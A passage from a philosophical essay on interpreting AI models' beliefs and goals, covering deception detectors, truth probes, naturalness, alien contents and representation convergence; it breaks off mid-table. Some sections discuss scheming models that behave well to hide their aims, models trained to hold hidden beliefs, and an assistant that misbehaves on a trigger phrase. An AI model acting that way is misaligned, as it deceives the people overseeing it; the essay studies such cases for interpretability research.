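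Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples they need to check a deception detector. To label an example as deceptive, researchers have to know what the model believes and wants, which is what they hoped to learn from the detector. Smith and colleagues say that attributing beliefs and goals to current language models is difficult at best and "possibly underdetermined" at worst.

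They give several reasons. A model that misbehaves whenever a message contains a trigger phrase, like the assistant with the rare phrase, might be following a strategy or just reacting to the phrase. A model told to act as a liar may have no intention of deceiving anyone. A prompt may also change what a model believes, so a model that says opposite things in two contexts may be honest both times.

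This is a different kind of indeterminacy from Lewis's. The plain and mixed interpretations of the assistant agree about what it would do in every situation, whereas Smith and colleagues describe rival interpretations that often predict different behaviour. A dog that whines at the door may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining leads to playing in the garden. We can test these explanations by seeing whether it stops whining when the owner is clearly sceptical. Smith and colleagues recommend similar tests for models. If a model's apparent beliefs kept changing with the prompt, the problem would be that no single interpretation fitted well, rather than that two fitted perfectly. Lewis was willing to accept indeterminacy of the first sort.

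In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tried to supply better examples by training 13 models to hold hidden beliefs, and checked for those beliefs in the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. Probes that detected prompted lying did much worse on these models. A method that read the written reasoning did better, reaching 0.82 accuracy, but partly because Cooney had used that same reasoning to check the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

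### The case for studying behaviour

Friedman and Duede think that researchers who look for beliefs inside models often start in the wrong place. They compare this to trying to discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. We have to notice that birds fly by flapping their wings before we can ask what feathers contribute. In another example, biologists studied how weakly electric fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. Observing the fish hunt showed that prey produce much narrower signals, and using those signals led to the discovery of a mechanism for filtering them.

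Their main objection to truth probes is that the probes rule out too few alternatives. A direction might represent what is reasonable, what is common knowledge or what experts widely believe, and each of these matches the label "true" in most datasets. The model might also accept a sentence, in the sense of treating it as good enough to act on, without believing it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while preparing his defence, whatever she privately believes. Acceptance can guide behaviour, apply to many subjects and be fairly coherent, so it can meet the criteria for belief.

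Friedman and Duede say we distinguish belief from acceptance by varying the situation, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas what someone accepts also depends on what is at stake. They propose studying models as participants in conversations, and varying the models' training, standing instructions, prompts and tools, and how much of the conversation they can see. For example, we could tell a model that a restaurant is open, then see whether it still relies on this when a mistake would ruin a wedding.

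This seems a better way to separate belief from acceptance than training another probe on true and false sentences about cities. But researchers want truth probes partly for systems that might behave well to hide their aims. Smith and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable schemer would be extremely hard to distinguish from an honest model by its behaviour. Friedman and Duede argue that behaviour should guide the search inside models, and that we can answer many practical questions about AI systems without deciding whether those systems have beliefs.

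### What is left for naturalness to decide

Most competing interpretations of truth directions aren't tied. A model's weights determine what activations any sentence would produce. If a sentence is true but not widely asserted, or the reverse, the direction's response to it counts in favour of either "true" or "widely asserted", even if nobody has run the test. Until more tests are run, we just don't know which interpretation fits better.

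"Widely believed by experts" is harder to rule out, because we need a sentence that experts are wrong about and whose truth we know. We could train a model only on text written before some discovery, but it would probably share the experts' mistake, as a reasonable believer with the same evidence would. Long sums are more useful, because nobody has worked most of them out, so experts have no beliefs about the answers.

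A defender of the expert hypothesis could switch to "what an expert would say after working it out". If we keep improving the expert, we end up with "what a perfectly informed and honest person would say". This differs from "true" only where nobody could discover the truth, as perhaps with the number of stars at some fixed moment. The model has no evidence about such things either, so the two interpretations are nearly tied. Naturalness favours "true", because the rival adds a person, and we have to mention the truth anyway to explain what she is informed about.

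The same goes for disjunctions. "True if the sentence is about cities, and popular if it is about anything else" is much less natural than "true". If a direction could be active only for sentences about cities, both contents would fit and we should choose "true".

No simple interpretation perfectly fits the directions found in real models. A long enough list of sentence types could describe exactly when a direction is active, including its failures on lists of five cities. As with the assistant and the rare phrase, this exact description wins if naturalness is only a tie-breaker, but "true" can win if we weigh naturalness against fit. Weighing seems more sensible here, because under the exact description the direction could never be wrong, and a state that can't misrepresent anything is hardly a belief. But we can't treat every failure as a mistake. In the early layers, the direction gets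 nearly all negated sentences backwards, which is too regular to be a series of mistakes.

A natural content also can't make up for a gerrymandered state. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction they found by training on all their data may be a combination of several narrower ones. Pushing a model's activations along most of the narrower directions strengthened its preference for correct answers to factual questions, while pushing along the general direction weakened it. The effects were small, and the questions suited the narrower directions better. Still, if the model uses only the narrower directions, "true" may describe the researchers' probe better than any single state of the model.

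The comparison between "true" and "what people write" is less one-sided. Suppose a direction usually tracks the truth but also responds a little to popular misconceptions. Neither interpretation fits perfectly, so naturalness has to help decide between them. If "what people write" means what they assert, then "people assert that Paris is in France" contains "Paris is in France" and adds the concepts of people and asserting. If naturalness is measured by length of definition, "true" should be more natural, because "it is true that Paris is in France" adds little or nothing to "Paris is in France".

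But "what people write" could instead mean that certain strings of characters often occur together. We can describe this pattern without mentioning Paris, France or assertion. It is also much closer to what a language model receives in its first stage of training. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that this stage rewards plausible continuations of text and puts no direct pressure on the model to represent the truth. There may be indirect pressure, since one record of where Paris is could help a model predict text by thousands of different writers. Yet for a system that has only encountered text, a pattern in the text may be simpler than a fact about a city, even if the fact is simpler in Lewis's basic terms.

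## Whose naturalness counts when the system is alien

If what is simple for a language model can differ from what is simple for people, a rule that favours natural contents has to specify what makes a content natural. Worldly naturalness depends on the world alone. Human-relative naturalness depends on human similarity judgements and interests. System-relative naturalness depends on what is simple for the system we are interpreting.

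When people interpret one another, the choice of standard rarely matters, because green is more natural than grue by any of these standards. But the standards can conflict when a system sorts things differently from people, and what we say the system wants may then depend on which one we use.

### The case for each standard

Lewis had worldly naturalness in mind. Its great advantage is that it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, including the thinker's. Williams gives an example from Hartry Field. Physicists before Einstein used "mass" in a way that fitted two quantities equally well: rest mass, which is the same for every observer, and relativistic mass, which also includes energy of motion. We would like to say that Newton was talking about rest mass. If rest mass is the more natural quantity, we can, even though nobody in Newton's time knew of the distinction.

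Worldly naturalness also applies to thinkers very unlike us. Williams imagines the Ectoplasmians, whose world has a completely different constitution from ours. English has no words for its most important features, but Lewis's measure would still rank that world's properties by their distance from whatever is fundamental there.

Parochial eligibility is Williams's version of human-relative naturalness. It measures definitions in a chosen language, such as English, instead of in Lewis's basic terms. "Shoe" and "string" are then basic terms, so the problem of scale disappears.

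Human standards of naturalness also seem to suit human contents. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* cites Noam Chomsky's remark that whether something is water depends on human interests. Tea is much closer to pure H2O than seawater is, but we count only seawater as water, and physics alone is unlikely to explain why.

Using ordinary English causes problems, though. English contains words like "refers", so the theory would use reference to explain reference. It would also favour the distinctions English makes over those of other languages. If French speakers applied "vert" to slightly bluer shades than English speakers call green, the theory might still wrongly imply that "vert" means green. In his earlier draft, Williams suggests removing confused terms and words about meaning and thought, and adding words for the neighbouring shades. The list would still be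 somewhat arbitrary. "Spork" is a basic term if we start from the English of 2000, but not if we start from the English of 1900. Williams is willing to leave out "grue", even though it has been an English word since Goodman introduced it, and describes the approach as "by design parochial and unprincipled". He defends it as an acceptable fallback if nothing better is available.

The case for system-relative naturalness starts from charity. Suppose a bee has found nectar in several flowers that share an ultraviolet marking. To human eyes, the flowers have nothing in common. The bee now flies to another flower with the marking. It would be perverse to interpret the bee as making a wild guess because we can't see what the flowers share. We can set out the reasoning like this:

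1. A charitable interpretation makes a system's beliefs and desires reasonable, given its evidence.
2. What a system can reasonably conclude from its evidence depends on which similarities it can detect and use.
3. So, for the purposes of charity, a content is natural to the extent that it groups things by those similarities.
4. Different systems can detect and use different similarities.
5. So one content can be more natural than another for one system, and less natural for a different system.

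The second premise is the controversial one. Imagine a creature whose brain makes it treat grue things alike. If its own way of sorting things sets the standard of naturalness, it can reasonably expect unobserved emeralds to be blue. Lewis would surely say that the creature is badly built, and that its inference is bad even if its brain makes the inference come naturally.

We can avoid this result by weakening the premise to the claim that a similarity can't support a thinker's conclusions if the thinker can't detect or use it. The bee can't reasonably generalise from a similarity that only humans can see, but it doesn't follow that every similarity a creature uses is a good basis for its conclusions. The system's abilities then limit which of the real similarities can support its conclusions, but something else has to determine which similarities are real.

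Williams raises a related idea, that creatures with "other kinds of internal engineering" might find a permuted reference relation easier to work with than ours. But he is discussing which theory of reference is easier for theorists to use, and he thinks a choice made on that basis would still be largely conventional. System-relative naturalness instead concerns what is easy for the thinker, which doesn't depend on who is theorising.

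### A dilemma for the interpreter

Worldly naturalness gives interpreters a standard that is the same for everyone but very hard to apply. On Lewis's theory, what the ancient Romans meant by their words depended partly on how the things they talked about were related to mass and charge. No Roman could have checked this, and we can't check it either for most of what people talk about. Even a physical definition of "yellow" might have to describe human eyes as well as light, because the way our eyes work makes very different mixtures of wavelengths look the same yellow.

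A defender of worldly naturalness can reply that interpreters need only rough comparisons, like the one between green and grue, but such comparisons are easy only when one candidate is built from the other. Suppose a creature visits only yellow flowers with an ultraviolet marking, and we want to know whether it is looking for the colour or the marking. Neither property is built from the other, and nobody knows which has the shorter definition in fundamental terms.

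Human-relative naturalness is much easier to apply, but it reintroduces the relativism it was meant to remove. Other interpreters might judge similarity by stelpfulness, as we judge it by helpfulness. If each group breaks the tie by its own standard, we will conclude that the assistant wants to help, and they will conclude that it wants its answers to be stelpful. For an interpretationist, no further fact shows that either group is mistaken.

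We could stipulate that everyone use the human standard, much as everyone could use the metre. The two groups would then agree, but it is hard to see why human judgements should determine what a very different creature wants. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* makes this point with the example of a lion. If the lion's interests differ from the interpreter's, the correct interpretation is surely the one sensitive to the lion's interests.

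Williams is more relaxed about having several standards. He sees no problem if different starting languages give slightly different relations of reference, since philosophers were worried about finding even one. He suggests that the Ectoplasmians' words may stand in a relation to things that is only analogous to reference in our sense. This may be acceptable for the word "spork", but it is much less satisfying for the assistant, because the plain and mixed interpretations assign it different desires. A developer who learns that the assistant wants to help in one sense of "wants", and wants something else in an equally good sense, still doesn't know what it is trying to do.

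*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* describes John Hawthorne's suggestion that every agent, and so every interpreter, has an interest in truth, because anyone interested in whether emeralds are green is thereby interested in whether it is true that they are green. This shared interest could justify interpreting others as having thoughts that can be true or false. The paper concludes that interpretationists can give interests a role without appealing to the peculiar interests of actual interpreters. But an interest in truth is too general to break our tie, since someone interested in whether emeralds are grue is equally interested in whether it is true that they are grue.

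Appealing to human similarity judgements also risks circularity. Williams objected to a theory on which a person's beliefs depend on the projects and beliefs of whoever interprets her, because the interpreter's own beliefs would then need an interpreter. Similarity judgements are mental states too, so a theory that uses them to explain content also has to explain their content. Starting instead from how people physically sort things wouldn't show which standard they are using. Before time t, for example, a pile of green emeralds is also a pile of grue ones.

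### Finding out what is simple for a system

System-relative naturalness seems to avoid both problems. What a model can detect and use doesn't depend on who is investigating it, and researchers can test it experimentally. But it is hard to do this without assuming the contents we are trying to discover. If we say that "helpful" is natural for the assistant because one of its states represents helpfulness, we have assumed the plain interpretation in order to defend it.

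Researchers could avoid labels by measuring how the assistant generalises. For example, they could train it to refuse one request and see which others it then refuses. They could also measure how close together its activations are for different inputs. Either method would show which cases are similar for the assistant before anyone has described the similarity. They could then use Lewis's ideas of spread and scatter, and count a content as natural for the assistant if it covers cases that are close together, with few other cases among them.

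This can't separate "helpful" from "stelpful". Exchanged worlds agree in everything the assistant receives and does, and we can choose them to agree in its internal states as well, so the distance between them is zero for the assistant. We turn the class of helpful worlds into the class of stelpful ones by exchanging worlds wherever the number of stars is even. Since each exchange moves a world zero distance, both contents have the same spread and scatter.

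To break the tie, we have to look at how things outside the assistant affect it. Users write thanks because an answer helped, and the number of stars doesn't affect this. Someone who prefers "stelpful" could redescribe this too, by saying stelpfulness causes thanks if the number of stars is odd and prevents them if it is even. We would reject that as a gerrymandered account of the causes, as we would in any science. But in doing so we are using worldly naturalness after all, in the role Lewis gave it in connection with causation.

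The most promising view therefore combines the two standards. The world determines which similarities are real, and the system's abilities determine which of them matter for interpreting it. This view requires less knowledge than Lewis's theory. To interpret the creature that visits yellow flowers, we need to know whether its eyes can detect the colour or the marking, and whether it uses that information to find flowers. We can do this without knowing which of the two is closer to physics. The combined standard is also the same for every interpreter, unless they disagree about which causal explanations are gerrymandered, and that disagreement would make it hard for them to agree on other questions too.

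Another difficulty is that a system usually detects its own inputs most directly. A language model's inputs are strings of characters, and a person's include patterns of light on the retina. If the most easily detected similarities were always the most natural, people would think about patches of light and never about apples. But an apple produces very different patterns from different angles and in different light. Someone who treats these patterns alike is using something they have in common, which is that they come from an apple. Similarly, if the assistant responded the same way to reports of a curdled sauce in any wording, the sauce would be a better candidate for what it was thinking about than any particular string, but if its responses changed with every change of wording, the strings would be the better candidate.

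### What kind of thing is a model?

Some individuals can't detect what others of their kind can. A person who has lost her sense of smell can still believe that the milk smells sour, so it would be a mistake to interpret her only by what she can detect. Lewis raises this issue in his postscript on Karl. He had asked how the physical facts about Karl determine Karl's beliefs and desires, but came to think this was the right question only if Karl was unique.

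Lewis illustrates the point with a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. One of its hardware states counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. Suppose a defect in one calculator gives the state different effects. If we looked only at that calculator, we would have no reason to interpret the state as storing that number. But Lewis thinks we would rightly say that the number is in the register, because the calculator is still a 58C.

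He says the same about people. Interpreting Karl's kind must mean finding a general scheme that assigns attitudes to physical states. The correct scheme is the one that does best overall across individuals, times, and ways those individuals might have been. Karl believes he is a fool if he is in the state that the best scheme for his kind identifies with that belief, even if the state does something unusual in him.

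This matters for the assistant that gives useless answers whenever a message contains a rare phrase. If other assistants of its kind help regardless of the phrase, it resembles the defective calculator. The state that counts as wanting to help in the others also counts as wanting to help in this one, and the phrase makes it malfunction. If every assistant of its kind has the same exception, we have no normal case to compare it with.

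A model could belong to several kinds, however:

| Possible kind | What it would allow | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of the model | Matching each internal state with the same state in another copy | Every copy has the same defects |
| Versions developed from the same base model | Comparing an altered version with the others, as with the calculators | Further training may change what a state does |
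| Models from the same training method with different random starting values | Comparing a model with ways it might have turned out | There may be no obvious way to match their states |
| All language models, or language models and people together | Using a very broad standard of what is normal | The members may share no relevant physical states |

Versions developed from the same base model seem closest to Lewis's calculators. They start with the same weights, so researchers have some basis for saying two versions are in the same state. But we would need to decide how to count versions. Suppose a company runs ten copies of the original assistant and a million copies of the one with the rare phrase. If every copy counts equally, the useless answers are now normal, and installing more copies has changed what the assistant wants. Lewis could reply that possible individuals count as well as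 actual ones, so the number of installed copies should matter less. He would then have to say which possible versions belong to the kind.

Lewis accepts that it may be unclear whether the broader or narrower kind is right. If different choices lead to conflicting attitudes, he treats this as another source of indeterminacy. He also admits that human brains might differ so much that Karl's kind contains only Karl and some of the ways he might have been. He would accept so narrow a kind if the facts required it, but not as a matter of principle. We may well have to accept kinds that narrow for AI models.

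Choosing a broader kind affects which similarities we count as usable by the system and which departures from normal we count as malfunctions. But it doesn't remove the original tie, because we can exchange worlds for every member of the kind.

### Contents for which people have no words

So far, the candidates have all been contents we can express in English, though some are strange. In a footnote to a second postscript, Lewis says language may well be unable to describe some of the complex shapes and tunes that figure in Karl's attitudes. The problem could be much greater for AI systems. Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that such systems could have alien contents, which human language does not or cannot express.

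Their simplest example is a data-mining system. People in a community are dying younger than they used to, and nobody knows why. Researchers give the system medical records, weather reports, crime statistics, social media posts and traffic data. It singles out one factor as crucial and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a disease that nobody has named yet. It might also fall outside categories like "disease" and "violence", in which case we would struggle even to know what to look for.

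We at least know that the data-mining system is sorting things into those that have the factor and those that don't. In Cappelen and Dever's other main example, we lack this kind of knowledge. A system makes maps and can redesign its own methods to represent places better. It adopts projections that seem less and less natural to us, combines spatial, temporal and political relations in one layout, and uses symbols whose significance depends on all the others. Eventually, people might be unable to recognise the results as maps.

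Cappelen and Dever also think that theories of what gives thoughts and words their content are too closely modelled on human beings. Some appeal to speakers' intentions, which an AI system might not have. They suggest that the content of the language model GPT-3's sentences might depend partly on how Common Crawl, the web archive used in its training, extracts and stores text. They think that claims about what fixes content need to be justified. If Alex claims that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing because of where its quartz crystals are, he has to explain why crystals have anything to do with meaning. Cappelen and Dever would look for the explanation in what contents are for, such as assessing whether a system's actions and changes of state are rational.

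They call this a further level of theory, which explains why different facts fix content for different kinds of system. They accept that the series of such levels may be endless. Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, doubts that we need them. He distinguishes a general theory of what determines meaning in any possible language from specific theories about particular languages, which are special cases of the general one. We can apply this distinction to naturalness. "Prefer contents that are simple for human beings" might be a good specific rule for interpreting people, but it would follow from the general rule "prefer contents that are simple for the system in question".

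In 2024, Cappelen and Dever thought that familiar AI systems had nothing like desires and only something analogous to beliefs. If so, charity about beliefs and desires would not apply to them directly. But in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They still say that we should be open to minds whose contents, or even kinds of mental state, differ from ours. Together, these claims make the choice of standard more pressing, because there would be beliefs and desires to interpret but no guarantee that we could express them.

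### How far a ranking of properties can reach

Eklund finds three grades of strangeness in Cappelen and Dever's discussion. The mildest, where he places the data-mining system, involves grue-like predicates, which sort things in ways that seem disjunctive to us. The next involves expressions from unfamiliar logical categories, so that a sentence might contain no names or predicates. The most extreme involves representations without truth conditions, such as constraints on probabilities. Eklund reserves the word "alien" for the last two, because a language with odd predicates still has a familiar structure.

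| Grade | Example | What a ranking of properties can do |
|---|---|---|
| Grue-like predicates | A factor common to some patients, birds and weather | Compare the candidate properties |
| Unfamiliar logical categories | A code whose symbols all belong to one category and together pick out a set of possible worlds | Compare what whole messages represent, but not what each symbol contributes |
| No truth conditions | A rule for adjusting probabilities | Nothing directly, since no property or set of worlds is the content |

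The code in the middle row comes from the philosopher Agustín Rayo. Each string of symbols corresponds to a set of possible worlds, but no single symbol names or describes anything. A whole string still has truth conditions, so Lewis could ask how natural its set of worlds is. But he could not use a ranking of properties to choose between two accounts of what a single symbol does, because neither account would assign the symbol a property.

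Sider's extension of naturalness to logical vocabulary could help here. If it makes sense to ask whether "or" is more natural than some gerrymandered connective, it might also make sense to ask this about expressions from categories that no human language contains. The extension would be less useful for representations without truth conditions. It could favour a rule that raises the probability of rain over one that raises the probability of "rain if and only if the number of stars is odd", since rain is the more natural ingredient. But comparing ingredients won't settle whether a state is a rule for adjusting the probability of rain or a belief that it is raining, because both candidates are about rain.

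It can be hard to tell which grade we are dealing with. Eklund describes a language in which "mortal senile wise" is a complete sentence. This looks alien, but it might just mean that something is mortal, senile and wise. Familiar sentences could also have an unfamiliar structure. Gabe Dupre argues that deep-learning systems process language very differently from people, who he thinks rely on innate abilities specific to language. Eklund thinks that if Dupre is right, a system's English sentences might conceivably lack the structure ours have, though he stresses how speculative this is. He sees less reason to expect a familiar structure in a language such a system developed for itself. A model's activations are more like a language of that kind than like English, since nobody designed them as a language for people to read.

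Eklund believes that alien languages are possible, mainly because he finds the arguments against them unconvincing. He is more cautious about particular examples. We can match all sorts of structured objects with sets of possible worlds, but that alone doesn't show that the objects represent anything. So an interpreter who finds no familiar contents in a model shouldn't immediately conclude that it has alien ones.

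### When the right content is not on the list

An interpreter can use naturalness to choose only among the candidates they have thought of. If the correct content is not among them, they may wrongly settle on one that suits human beings.

Suppose the data-mining system has flagged 100 cases, all from before 2030, and is tracking a factor that is present in all of them and has no name. An interpreter notices that 90 of the cases involve an infectious disease. She also considers the content "involves an infectious disease and is observed before 2030, or involves poverty and is not observed before 2030", which fits the same 90. She chooses "infectious disease" because it is more natural. She is right about which of the two is more natural, but the system is tracking neither.

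The ten remaining cases ought to make her suspicious. If naturalness is only a tie-breaker, a content that fits all 100 cases will replace hers as soon as someone thinks of it. If she weighs naturalness against fit, she may instead decide that the system made ten mistakes. That can be right, but the more weight she gives naturalness, the more evidence of an alien content she will dismiss as error.

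Human judgements of naturalness make this worse, because things that share a real similarity can look like an arbitrary list to someone who lacks the right concept. Rusting, burning and breathing seem to have little in common until we learn that they all involve oxidation. The patients, the birds and the high-pressure area might also share something real. If they do, an interpreter who relied on human standards would reject the correct content as gerrymandered even if somebody suggested it.

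System-relative evidence offers a partial safeguard. The interpreter could check whether the system treats the ten cases as it treats the other 90. If its activations are similar for all 100, and training it on some of the ten changes what it does with the rest of the 100, the ten probably aren't mistakes. If it handles the ten differently and less consistently, they may be mistakes. She can do this without having a word for what the cases share.

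She could also list a candidate that has no name. Cappelen and Dever describe two ways to introduce a word, such as "gloobish", for a category that only the system uses. We could define "gloobish" as "has whatever feature the system picks out when its red light flashes". This is easy, but we learn nothing new about the feature. Or we could use the word to mean the feature itself, much as people can use a technical term correctly by relying on experts. Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether we can rely on an AI system in this way, because it may have no knowledge for us to defer to.

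A name at least stops the interpreter from treating the best human description as the whole truth. Cappelen and Dever deny that a translation is always available, since there may be no human category that matches the system's. Where there is no match, they suggest looking for a human content that is similar to the alien one or captures part of it, as a verbal description captures part of a painting. Such an approximation would be useful in a thought log as long as the log marked it as one.

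Cappelen and Dever apply this to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. We can't give exactly this law to a system that lacks the concept of injury. We might find that the system has its own concept that is suitably related to injury, perhaps because facts about human flourishing help determine that concept's content. But the two concepts could still differ in some cases.

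The assistant might likewise have a goal that seems arbitrary to us but is simple for the assistant, one that includes nearly every helpful answer and a few harmful ones. The plain and mixed interpretations would then both be wrong, though we would still be right to prefer the plain one. A log that read "goal: help the user" would mislead its readers about the harmful answers.

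## Evidence on whether models and people sort the world alike

A human description of a model's goal is more likely to mislead the more the model's categories differ from people's. If trained systems generally end up with the same categories as people, our judgements of naturalness are some guide to what a model's states represent, even if nobody can define "helpful" in terms of charge and mass. If they don't, an interpreter who picks the content that seems natural to her will often be wrong. There is evidence on both sides, but much of it compares models with one another rather than with people.

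### Measuring what two models find similar

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In the hypothesis, pictures and texts are like shadows of the same world, and a capable enough network can work back from either to that world.

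Huh and colleagues tested whether two networks sort things alike by comparing which items have similar activations in each. They couldn't compare the activations number by number, because the seventh neuron in one network has nothing to do with the seventh neuron in another. They used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For a picture of a cat, for example, we find the ten pictures whose activations in a vision model are closest to the cat's, and the ten captions whose activations in a language model are closest to those of the cat's caption. If three of those captions belong to three of those pictures, the cat scores 0.3. The models' overall score is the average for all the items. It is 1 if every item has the same neighbours in both models, and about 0.01 for unrelated models and a collection of 1,024 items.

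Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models, even though they had learned from text alone. But the highest agreement score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

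They suggest several reasons for convergence. Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. They also prove a result about an idealised world in which every kind of observation preserves all the information about events. Certain learners in this world come to measure the similarity of two observations a and b, up to a constant, by

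log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))],

which is high when a and b occur together more often than they would by chance. Since pictures and texts record the same events, both kinds of learner arrive at the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so Huh and colleagues accept that the proof doesn't strictly apply to them.

In one of their examples, language models arrange the names of colours roughly as people perceive the colours, with similar ones close together. A method that only counts which colours occur together in photographs produces roughly the same arrangement. This gives some support for attributing thoughts about green to a model. However, people wrote the models' training text, and engineers designed the cameras to suit human eyes, so neither source is independent of how people see colour.

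### What larger tests found

Two papers from 2026 show that the original evidence supports less than the hypothesis claims. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some measures of similarity rise with network size even if the networks have nothing in common. Networks with more neurons per layer score higher by chance, and networks with more layers give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions among the pictures, recorded the resulting scores, and counted only agreement above that level.

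When the correction was applied to 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of how well the overall arrangements match. It stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. The models still agreed about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart the neighbours were. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that this agreement is weaker than the idealised proof implies. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that such comparisons change two things at once, because measures of overall arrangement cover more than neighbours and also depend more on exact geometry.

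In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that even the agreement about neighbours is very detailed. In a collection of about a thousand pictures, a cat's ten nearest neighbours may be the only other animals, so two models can agree because the collection contains no closer matches. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the ten-neighbour score for agreement between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still agreed well. One of their illustrations shows two sensible but different ways of sorting cars. The vision model matches a car with another in the same pose, while the language model matches it with one of the same make.

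As the collection grew, agreement stayed stable if the number of neighbours was kept at 1 per cent of the items. The models therefore share broad categories, which Koepke and colleagues say we should expect from overlapping internet data. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to between 100 and 250 words. Among recent language models, the upward trend in agreement did not continue when the researchers measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but it partly continued when they used tests closer to predicting text.

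These results give an interpreter some reason to expect a model to distinguish animals from vehicles, but much less to expect it to draw finer distinctions where people do. The distinction between a helpful answer and one that merely pleases the user may well be one of these finer ones.

### The same arrangement with different contents

Even perfect agreement about similarity would not show that two systems represent the same things. In a sealed tank, for example, the pressure rises steadily with the temperature. If one model records the temperature and another records the pressure, then after a change of scale the distance between any two states of the tank is the same in both models, even though they represent different properties of the gas.

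Reversing a direction also leaves all distances unchanged, so comparing distances or neighbours cannot show which end means "helpful". *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the models are supposed to be converging to.

Similarity still provides some evidence about content, as in the example of the curdled sauce. But to infer what a model's states represent from how they are arranged, we also need to know how those states depend on the world and how the model uses them.

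### When two agents' concepts must be translatable

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, approach the question mathematically. They ask when two agents who make the same predictions must have concepts that translate into each other. A latent variable is something an agent uses to explain its observations but may not observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas. Suppose Alice and Bob each use a latent variable to explain how two parts of the world are related. There are three conditions:

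1. **Agreement.** Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they could observe in the two parts.
2. **Mediation.** Each agent's variable explains the whole connection between the parts. Once we know its value, observing one part tells us nothing more about the other.
3. **Redundancy.** Either part is enough on its own to work out the value of Alice's variable.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that, given agreement and mediation, Alice can be certain of recovering her variable from whichever variable Bob uses if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. They call a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent.

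In a simple case adapted from one of their examples, Alice and Bob have two photographs of a bicycle, which is either red or blue. Each photograph shows the colour and may, by chance, have a speck of dust on it. Alice's variable is the colour. Once we know the colour, we can learn nothing more about the second photograph from the first, so mediation holds. We can also see the colour in either photograph, so redundancy holds.

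Bob uses a more complicated variable, the colour together with whether the first photograph has a speck of dust on it. This also satisfies mediation. We can translate it into Alice's variable by ignoring the speck, but we can't translate Alice's variable into Bob's, because we can't work out from the colour whether there is a speck. Bob's variable fails redundancy, since we can't work that out from the second photograph either.

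The example also shows why redundancy is necessary. Bob could use the whole first photograph as his variable, or the whole second one, since each satisfies mediation. If Alice wants to recover her variable from anything Bob might use, she must be able to recover it from each photograph alone.

The theorem also holds approximately, which matters because real cases are rarely this exact. In another example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 tosses. The two results usually agree. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that knowing the coin's bias leaves about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result, compared with 1 bit for a single toss of a fair coin.

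This suggests a way to measure naturalness without defining properties in terms of physics. A property would be natural to the extent that separate parts of the world carry the same information about it and the property explains how those parts are connected. Temperature scores high on this measure because any moderately large portion of a gas in equilibrium reveals the temperature of the rest. Helpfulness might score fairly high, since a user's thanks and her later success both reflect it, although her mood could also affect both.

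The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions, though. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the world into parts, and this division plays much the same role as Lewis's basic terms. If we put the colours from both photographs in one part and the specks from both in the other, nothing connects the parts, and colour is no longer a natural latent. The theorem also applies only if Bob's variable explains the whole connection between the parts, and a network that relies on many rough shortcuts might not have such a variable. In many cases, no natural latent exists.

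Natural latents can't break the tie between the plain and mixed interpretations of the assistant. On the plain interpretation, the assistant expects thanks when its answer is helpful, and on the mixed one, when its answer is stelpful. The two interpretations predict the same messages, so if helpfulness is a natural latent for the assistant on the plain interpretation, stelpfulness is one on the mixed interpretation. The theorem then guarantees a translation that matches "helpful" with "stelpful". The translation shows which state of one model corresponds to which state of the other, but not what either state is about.

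Wentworth and Lorell also suggest that systems with limited capacity will tend to find natural latents, because these are the smallest variables that account for the correlations between parts of the data. This is a plausible reason to expect people and models to converge, but it is not part of the proof.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

Image classifiers provide the clearest evidence that models can rely on categories people lack. Researchers can make a classifier label a picture of a dog as a cat by changing the picture too slightly for people to notice. Such pictures are called adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the classifier may be responding to something that does help predict the label, whereas many researchers had regarded these examples as malfunctions.

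In "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Ilyas et al. call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if small changes to the picture can destroy or reverse that correlation. To find out whether non-robust features are useful on their own, they altered pictures so that a classifier put them in a different class, then labeled them with that class. A picture that looks to us like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

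| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary pictures, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ordinary pictures, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
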